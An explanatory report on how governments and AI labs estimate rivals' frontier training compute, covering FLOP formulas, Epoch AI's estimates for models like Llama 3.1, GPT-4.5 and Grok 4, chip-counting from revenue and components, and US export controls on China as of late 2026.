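# How governments and AI labs gather and reconcile evidence about rivals' frontier training runs

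## What is being estimated and who wants to know

Developers create frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, through very large computations called training runs. They rarely publish how much computing power a run took, so governments and rival companies act on rough estimates. Export officials in Washington want to know whether Chinese developers are getting around limits on chip sales. Defense planners want some warning of what an adversary's systems will be able to do. Diplomats who might one day negotiate a limit on AI development would need to check that the other side was complying. Developers also track each other for commercial reasons.

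*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores 14 AI developers on what they disclose, shows how little is public. Only IBM and Writer, neither of which makes frontier models, publish the compute of their final training run. ("Compute" means both the capacity of a set of chips and the amount of calculation they have done.) DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came third on this part of the index with a score of 44%, partly because it discloses the duration and hardware of its final run. Developers disclose least about the models that took the most compute, which are the ones outsiders care about.

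American officials cannot learn about frontier AI systems simply by asking the developers. Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told a Senate committee that private American companies develop these systems with "little visibility available to Congress or the executive branch".

### How a frontier model is made

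A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output. The parameters of today's leading models probably take up several terabytes. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds the model trillions of words of text, has it predict what comes next, and slightly adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. Thousands of specialized chips in a data center share this work.

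Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. One operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, and the total FLOP used in training measures the size of a run. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Training compute depends on these active parameters, so a very large model can take fairly little compute to train.

Chips never reach the speed on their specification sheet, because they wait for data and for one another, and machines break down. Utilization is the fraction of the theoretical speed that a run achieves. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 15 to 35% for the main phase of training when estimating the cost of two Chinese companies' runs. That range alone leaves an estimate uncertain by a factor of more than two. Estimates also depend on how long a run lasts.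 Epoch AI, the research institute that published the analysis, finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

After the main phase, the developer trains the model further on tasks. It shows the model examples of good answers, then has it attempt problems (in programming or mathematics, say) and rewards it for success. Some of the material may come from another model's outputs, and training on these is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, as Toner points out, but distilling a competitor's models is disputed. When training ends, the developer may use the model internally for a while (internal deployment) before offering it to the public. Running a finished model to answer requests, called inference, also takes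 a great many chips.

### Six quantities

Most public argument is about the compute used in the final training run, the one that produced the released model. This quantity is measured in FLOP for a single model, and it excludes the earlier experiments the developer ran to work out how to train that model.

Most spending on research compute goes to work other than final training runs, including smaller trial runs, generating synthetic training data, and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. For two Chinese developers, each over a twelve-month period, they put the share at 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax.

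The two Chinese totals come from documents that the companies filed for their Hong Kong stock listings in January 2026. This is good evidence by the standards of this field because companies are legally liable for what their prospectuses say, although Z.ai's figure covers only computing services bought from others and omits the machines it owns. The cost of the final runs is Epoch's own estimate and is less reliable. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and without that model's family the company's share falls to roughly 12%. These are also shares of spending, and the final run's share of the actual FLOP is probably higher because experiments keep chips less busy than a big run does. Still, comparing one lab's final run with another lab's annual research budget can give an answer that is wrong by a factor of four to ten, even if neither company has hidden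 anything.

A company's chips, by contrast, are a stock of equipment that it can use for many purposes. Since companies buy different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak speed by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses speeds from specification sheets and doesn't account for utilization.

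The number of chips a company owns is a poor guide to how many its AI lab can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold. But Google rents out a large part of its fleet and uses another part for things like recommending content. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, with a 90% range from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The range is wide because Google does not publish how it divides its chips.

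Chips can also have a buyer but sit unused. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s, which match the H100 in peak speed, were sitting in Hong Kong until Beijing let them into mainland China. That is about as much compute as Epoch attributes to all of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The number is somewhat suspect because Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China of this chip generation in the quarter to October 2026, which would come to $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales to China, or they came by another route, or the count is too high.

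Developers can also rent chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware themselves. Epoch's median estimate is that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all in other companies' data centers. The estimate starts from OpenAI's own statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI has a reason to look large to investors, but Epoch gets a broadly similar answer from press reports of its cloud spending. Rented capacity can change hands quickly. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from a competitor, xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI). According to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer in The Standard, some Chinese firms use Nvidia chips in overseas data centers instead of buying their own, so a count of the chips in China would miss that capacity.

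Compute used to serve users comes out of the same fleet. Epoch concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share the year before. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on machines that OpenAI does not control, and counting those machines would raise OpenAI's total by perhaps 25%. A developer can also move at least some chips from serving to training, so a large serving fleet is partly a reserve for training.

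Capability, meaning what a model can do, is the one quantity on this list that outsiders can measure directly, because anyone with access to a model can test it. Testers can still disagree. A 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's benchmarking of its own Mythos models puts them on a new and higher trend, while Epoch's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself, which may be the one that matters most to a defense ministry.

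A model's capability is weak evidence of how much compute its developer used. Denain and Wu point out that a developer that learns from the leaders which ideas work can skip much of the experimentation and get similar results for a fraction of the cost. If a lab with few known chips produces a strong model, the explanation might be hidden chips, distillation or good engineering. Toner considers the evidence of Chinese distillation strong but still warned the senators against making policy on the assumption that Chinese advances rest only on theft.

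### US export controls as of early December 2026

Export controls are government rules on which chips and chip-making tools companies may sell to whom. The United States has applied them to China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) partly relaxed them by moving applications to sell China the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Conditions included a cap on Chinese volumes at half of what US customers received, Financial Express reports, and Beijing restricted imports to favor domestic processors. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped these shipments and gave no reason. A rule in force since November 19 then tightened the controls, as Morrison Foerster's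 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in certain other countries, the use of more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". TechCrunch puts that at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same rule added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers, and formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS had never enforced. Three further bills were on their way into the annual defense act but were not yet law when Eastland reported on them for Bloomberg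 on December 4 in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. One would require a tracking mechanism on exported chips.

### Who needs which number, and what a mistake costs

BIS mainly needs to know how many chips are owned and how many are rented, sorted by who ultimately controls the customer. The November rule passes much of this work to the sellers, so chipmakers and cloud companies now need their own estimates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter must obtain the foreign data center's checks on its own customers, and that if the data center will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

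If officials overestimate the flow of chips to Chinese labs, they restrict harmless trade. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia, which had a backlog of orders and shareholders to reassure, said the rule would not affect its revenue. If officials underestimate the flow, chips get past the controls while Washington believes the controls are working. The same error can also support opposing policies. If an estimate of a Chinese final run is far too low, one official may read it as proof that the controls work, and another as proof that they are pointless, since good models evidently need few chips.

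Beijing has the reverse problem. When it restricts H200s to make room for domestic processors, it relies on an estimate of how much compute Chinese chips can supply. An overestimate leaves its own labs short of compute, while an underestimate keeps them dependent on a foreign supplier that can stop shipping from one quarter to the next, as Nvidia did.

Intelligence agencies and defense planners care most about capability and serving capacity. They prefer to learn of a capability before it appears, and a large training run under way hints at what is coming. Serving capacity matters because the number of chips limits how many copies of a model an adversary can run at once, for example in a cyber campaign. IFP wants US agencies to collect better intelligence on foreign AI development and to build ways of monitoring compute without the other side's cooperation. It also wants at least $84 million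 a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Underrating a rival leaves networks undefended against tools the agency did not think existed, while an agency that overrates one may press its own side to field systems before anyone has tested them properly, and the rival will notice the rush and respond.

Arms-control negotiators are, for now, mostly hypothetical users of these estimates. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, and IFP proposes that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Any limit would have to name one of the six quantities, and each would leave something out. A cap on final runs would ignore the experiments that make up most of the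 spending, and a cap on chips owned would ignore rented ones. A false alarm could wreck the agreement by leading one government to accuse another that had complied, while a missed breach would give the violator a lead over a rival that had kept to the limit. Where estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, inspectors could hardly enforce a cap with a narrower margin than that.

Competing labs want to know a rival's research compute, which affects how soon its next model will arrive, and its serving capacity, which affects how many customers it can take. Like everyone else, they have to guess. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. Epoch's analysis of May 2026 relied partly on that memo, even though OpenAI gains if Anthropic looks small. Large sums depend on such guesses. OpenAI's president testified that the company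 would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent the year before. A lab that overestimates its rivals' capacity can commit to capacity it will struggle to pay for, and one that underestimates it may lose customers to a competitor because it can't serve them. Even with an accurate estimate, a lab can misjudge the cause of a rival's lead and buy chips to catch up when the rival's advantage was a better training method.

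## Calculating the compute of a training run

Analysts have two standard ways to calculate how much compute a final training run used. They can count the arithmetic operations needed to train the model, or work out how many operations the chips performed during the run. Both calculations are simple, but developers rarely publish the inputs, so much of the work is finding substitutes for them.

### Counting from the model

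The first formula needs only two numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, roughly four characters of English for Meta's Llama 3 models. If the developer trains a model on the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice.

The 6 is the number of operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, they multiply the parameter by an incoming number and add the result to a running total, which is two operations. To work out how to improve the prediction, they then calculate how the error depends on every parameter and on every intermediate result. These two sets of calculations each take about as much work as the prediction, so they add four operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, uses the same 1:2 ratio of prediction to correction.

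*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to several open models. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *UberWeb* counts only active parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion active ones, so an analyst who used the total would overestimate its compute 18-fold.

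Anyone can count the parameters of a model that is available to download, but people outside the company have to rely on the developer's word for the other half of the calculation, the number of training tokens, because they can't count those themselves.

### Counting from the hardware

The second formula doesn't require any knowledge of the model:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

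Epoch's worked example is iGPT-L, an image model from 2020. Its developer said that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip that can do 125 trillion operations a second. Epoch assumed 30% utilization and calculated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Nvidia gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one, so the estimate can be off by a factor of two if the developer doesn't disclose the format. Utilization is also uncertain. Epoch considers 30 to 50% typical for large training runs, though Denain and Wu assumed less for Z.ai and MiniMax. Because of this guesswork, Epoch prefers to count from the model whenever it has enough information.

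### Testing the formulas on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, for outsiders to try both formulas on the same run. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same total. This isn't much of a test, since Meta may well have used the same formula.

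The hardware provides a better check. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for training the 405B model (the card's total of 39.3 million includes two smaller models). At full 16-bit speed, H100s would do 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30.84 million hours. The run needed 3.8 × 10²⁵, so utilization was about 35%.

Meta reports 38 to 43%. Most of the difference probably arises because Meta's figure covers only the time the chips were training, while the hours on the model card presumably include stoppages. The run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, mostly because of hardware faults, and Meta says only that the share of time spent on useful training was "higher than 90%".

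The factor of 6 also leaves out the arithmetic used to relate each token to the others in the passage, which grows with the length of the passage, not with the number of parameters. Nvidia's instructions for benchmarking the same model give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a passage that the Llama Team's setup would divide into 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the formula gives. Meta reports 41% utilization for 16,384 chips working on passages of this length. If Meta counts operations as Nvidia does, correcting for both problems lowers its figure to between 34 and 38%, in line with the chip-hours. Near the end of the run, Meta trained on passages of up to 128,000 tokens, for which the formula leaves out considerably more.

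An outsider who has a run's total chip-hours should use a lower utilization than the one engineers quote. Multiplying Meta's chip-hours by its own 41% gives a result 18% too high, which is a small error for this field. An outsider who knew only the size of the cluster would have done worse, because Meta trained the model on at most 16,000 of the cluster's 24,000 chips.

All of these numbers come from Meta, which was promoting the model and had an interest in looking competent. But to mislead anyone who runs both calculations, Meta would have had to falsify its token count and chip-hours consistently. Outsiders can't make this comparison when a company gives only one number.

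### Estimating closed models

For closed models, analysts usually have to infer at least one of the inputs. Sometimes they have some information about the cluster. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, for instance, uses secondhand reports of how many chips OpenAI used and for how long.

Companies sometimes mention what a training run cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". An analyst can convert that into FLOP by dividing it by the hourly rental price of a chip and putting the resulting chip-hours into the hardware formula. At $2 an hour, $40 million pays for 20 million H100-hours, or 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization. But "a few" might mean two or eight, and the rental price, number format and utilization are also guesses. Epoch AI used a similar remark to estimate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute and got a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵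 to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost a factor of ten. A company can also make a model look cheap by leaving expenses out of the figure.

A model's price and speed are weak clues to its size. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $5 for GPT-4o, and *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, says the prices probably reflect its size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses output speed to argue that OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from. But the price includes a profit margin, and the speed depends on the chips and on how many users share them. Neither gives the number of training tokens, which the first formula also requires.

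When analysts have no other evidence, they can estimate a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch uses models whose compute is known to fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the closed model's score and takes the median across the available benchmarks. Because developers keep getting better results from the same compute, Epoch fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

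Epoch tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. They were too high for all three Chinese models whose individual results Epoch lists. The estimate was 4.6 times the actual compute for DeepSeek-V2 and nearly twice for Qwen2.5 72B, but close for Qwen2. Three models don't establish a pattern, but the direction makes sense, because the method overestimates compute when a developer gets unusually good results from it. Such an overestimate could be mistaken for evidence of smuggled chips. The test also covers only models whose developers disclosed enough to check the estimates, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is for the undisclosed models that analysts need it for.

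### Epoch's database and its grades

Epoch keeps the most widely used public collection of these estimates. By about mid-2025, it had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the European Union's AI regulation, and could not rule out another 22. The evidence behind these entries varies considerably.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence | Epoch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
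| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and duration | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Remarks about cost | Low-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Training time, chips and company statements | High-precision |

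The database's documentation defines a slightly different set of grades. "Confident" means Epoch is 90% sure the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. For "Likely" the factor is 10, and for "Speculative" it is 31, so the top of a speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom. Epoch sometimes gives a much narrower range. It thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of four. The labels aren't entirely consistent, as the documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate.

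The grades reflect how much Epoch had to assume, not whether its sources were truthful. Epoch labels its Grok 3 estimate "high-precision" even though it relies partly on statements by xAI and Elon Musk, who had an incentive to impress investors and customers.

Epoch AI says its counts include only publicly announced, notable models whose compute it can estimate, so a model that a company keeps for internal use won't appear. The main compute figure also leaves out fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which Epoch records in a separate column. What counts as fine-tuning depends partly on how the developer describes it.

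### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI has published evidence for two quite different estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. The table's figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP comes from benchmark scores. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, however, Epoch estimated that the run took 90 to 165 days on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a size based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Epoch did not convert these figures into FLOP in that analysis. At 40% utilization, the low figures together give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ones 5.6 × 10²⁶, about two to nine times the benchmark estimate.

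The hardware figures are probably more accurate. Epoch says it has more evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP, and GPT-4.5 seems to have been a weak model for its size. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A benchmark-based method will underestimate the compute of any model that underperforms. The hardware estimate could still be wrong in either direction. OpenAI may not have used the whole site throughout, just as Meta did not use its whole cluster. But an OpenAI engineer has said the company had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one was big enough, so images of one site could miss part of the run.

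GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Pre-training is the main phase of a training run, and post-training covers everything after it. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Around September 2024, they found a much better way to post-train models to reason through problems. Epoch estimates that this lets a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can now get the same result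 with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch calls the tenfold reduction a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

This explains how OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it wouldn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get an even better one. Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't have time, because post-training a very large model takes more experiments and more high-quality data, and rivals were already ahead in coding. This is plausible, but it's an inference about OpenAI's incentives and decisions, and Epoch gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5. The claim that GPT-5 used less compute also covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

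Epoch did not expect the decline to last. It predicted that GPT-6, which OpenAI began to release a year later, would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5. Test scores can't show whether it did, because Epoch doesn't apply its benchmark method to reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer.

### Grok 4

Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, relies heavily on the company's vague public statements. Epoch started from what it knew about Grok 3, assumed how much xAI had scaled up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. It then calculated the cost from rental prices and, separately, from the price of buying and powering the chips, and got $490 million both times. This agreement is only limited support for the estimate, because both calculations start from the same number of chip-hours.

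Epoch AI puts Grok 4's total training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Given the chip-hours, this implies 57% utilization at 16-bit speed, which is above Epoch's typical range and far above Meta's 35%. At 35%, the same chip-hours would yield only 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI may have done some of the training in an 8-bit format, or either the compute total or the chip-hour figure may be inaccurate.

xAI did make one fairly specific claim. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, it said that it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. (Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-reward part of post-training.) But the claim is hard to use without knowing the starting point. If reinforcement learning made up 1% of Grok 3's compute and nothing else changed, a tenfold increase would raise the total from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 5.0 × 10²⁶.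 If it made up 10%, the total would be 8.7 × 10²⁶.

In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch still listed it as the largest known training run. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by that point. Either growth has slowed, as Epoch thinks it did for a while in 2025, or developers have made larger runs without releasing enough information for anyone to estimate their compute.

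### How post-training and distillation weaken the link

Analysts can infer a model's training compute from its capabilities only if models of similar ability took similar amounts of compute to train. Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation all weaken that relationship and make the compute harder to count.

The 6 in the first formula is correct only if the developer trains on every token the model processes. In much of post-training, the model writes text that the developer then throws away. When Meta post-trained Llama 3, for example, it typically had the model write 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, picked the best one and trained on that. Writing a token takes only the prediction step, or two operations per parameter. If the answers were equally long, Meta spent 6 operations per parameter on training for each token it kept, plus 20 to 60 on writing that the standard formula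 leaves out.

Reinforcement learning also involves many attempts at each problem, and outsiders don't know how many. This hardly mattered when post-training took 1% of a run's compute, but by 2025 the part of the run that outsiders are worst at counting was growing the fastest. That year, Epoch cited an estimate that developers could scale up the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months, though Epoch did not expect that pace to last much more than a year.

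Synthetic data and distillation raise a different problem. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, it isn't obvious whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives three totals for Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that learned partly from the predictions of a larger "teacher" model. Its own training took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the compute used to produce the teacher's predictions brings the total to 2.5 × 10²⁴, and adding the teacher's training as well brings it to 5.8 × 10²⁴, more than four times the first figure.

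The smallest figure is the right one for estimating how busy Google's chips were during that run, and the largest for estimating what it would take to build such a model from scratch. If the teacher model belongs to a competitor, most of the compute behind a model's abilities may have been run on someone else's chips, and a count of the developer's own hardware would not include it.

Distillation itself can take very little compute. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into another model. Alibaba trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so distilling R1 into it with 4 billion more would add about 0.02%. After distillation from R1, this model scored 93.9% on MATH, a set of math problems, compared with 97.3% for R1. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 59.1%, compared with 71.5% for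 R1. An analyst who inferred compute from the math scores would therefore get a much higher figure than one who used the science scores.

Across a broad range of tasks, distillation saves less compute, and the savings are harder to measure. Epoch AI points to Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so Epoch treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed in that case. Epoch tentatively thinks distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but probably not a tenfold one.

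Developers can also catch up by working out a rival's methods. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, took perhaps 4 × 10²⁵, but it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute, and it estimated GPT-4o's compute from benchmark scores. The apparent tenfold gap in efficiency may partly reflect error in that method.

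## Counting a rival's chips

The number of chips a developer or country can use largely determines what it could train next, so an estimate of one training run shows little about its future runs. Nobody publishes a worldwide chip count, so analysts build one from company accounts. They estimate how many chips each manufacturer has sold, convert the totals to H100-equivalents and work out who bought them. This works fairly well for American companies, which have to report to shareholders, and much less well for chips that Huawei makes or smugglers take into China.

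### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips but rarely says how many. To estimate the number, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's revenue from data-center computing, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. It subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest between chip models using what executives tell investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

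The result depends heavily on that price. By Epoch's reckoning, Nvidia earned about $126 billion through October 2025 from the H100 and H200, the main chips of its Hopper generation. At around $30,000 each, that makes 4.2 million chips. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said the company sold 4 million of them outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. At Huang's price, Epoch's revenue figure would mean 5 million chips. For the newer Blackwell generation, Epoch's model gives 2.5 million chips, while Huang's statement implies 3 million. (Huang actually said 6 million, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.)

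Google doesn't report sales of its TPU chips, so Epoch uses the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI hardware in 2025. Around 65% of that came from custom chips, and Google probably bought about 90% of those, which puts its spending at roughly $12 billion. To estimate the price of a TPU, Epoch adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch estimates that the newest model, the TPUv7, costs about $5,000 to make and sells for about $12,000. One semiconductor research firm puts the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

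Analysts can also estimate chip production from factory capacity. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make, and advanced packaging to join the memory to the processor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements, notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates this packaging. Since each chip model uses a known amount of memory and packaging, the capacity for either one limits how many chips anyone can produce. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* makes this conversion between components and chips, partly to help check whether H200 exports to China meet a US licensing condition that they not reduce the supply for American customers.

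Estimates of Amazon's Trainium2 chips show how much results can differ by method. In February 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 million that year. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated, mainly from evidence about Amazon's data centers, that the company had 2.5 million in total. A month later, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch attributes about 300,000 of those to 2024, which leaves about 1.1 million for 2025, in line with Morgan Stanley's forecast. Epoch's own estimate was about 1.8 times the total Amazon disclosed.

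Some Chinese chipmakers publish more than Google does. Cambricon, a Beijing company listed in Shanghai, reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for embedded devices, which leaves about 110,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip. Each has about a quarter of an H100's speed, so the total is roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents.

### Conversion, owners and losses

Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit calculations, which works badly for some of them. Nvidia made the H20 slow at arithmetic to comply with US export controls, but gave it fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, according to ChinaTalk's 2026 analysis *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. By that measure of speed, they are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, although ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at serving users. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a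 separate index for inference that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Analysts then assign the chips to owners. Nvidia says about half of its data-center revenue comes from the biggest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, and financial analysts estimate how that half divides among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI checks these shares against what each company says it spends on buildings and equipment. It raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-center sales from 11% to about 13%, because 11% would have meant that the fraction of Meta's spending going to Nvidia fell during an AI building boom.

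Hyperscalers also get a discount, so a given share of the revenue buys them a somewhat larger share of the chips. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, then

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10%, hyperscalers get 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer.

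A full account would subtract chips that are not in use. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, because its figures start from sales. But sales often go to companies that assemble servers, so the count can include chips that won't be running in a data center for weeks or months. Epoch also mostly doesn't subtract retired chips. It counts cumulative sales since 2022 and assumes that a chip lasts three to six years, except at CoreWeave, a large company that rents out AI chips, where it assumes that half of the 2022 fleet was gone by the end of 2023. Retirements don't matter much yet, because about half of the computing power it counts dates from 2025, but they will matter more if sales slow down.

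### The balance in mid-2026

Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI's data as of 2026, report 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belonged to owners in China and 3.36 million to others. These figures are in H100-equivalents, though the paper mistakenly presents them as numbers of chips. Epoch puts the total sold through 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, and counts one Blackwell B200 as about 2.5 of them.

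The balance is already out of date. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at just over 15 million, and Epoch AI last updated the underlying data on November 24. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to work out which countries the chips went to. It reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. In the balance by owner, China has only 5.5%. Part of the difference is probably smuggled chips, which that balance leaves out of China's total. Adding Epoch's median estimate of them would raise China's share by owner to almost 9%.

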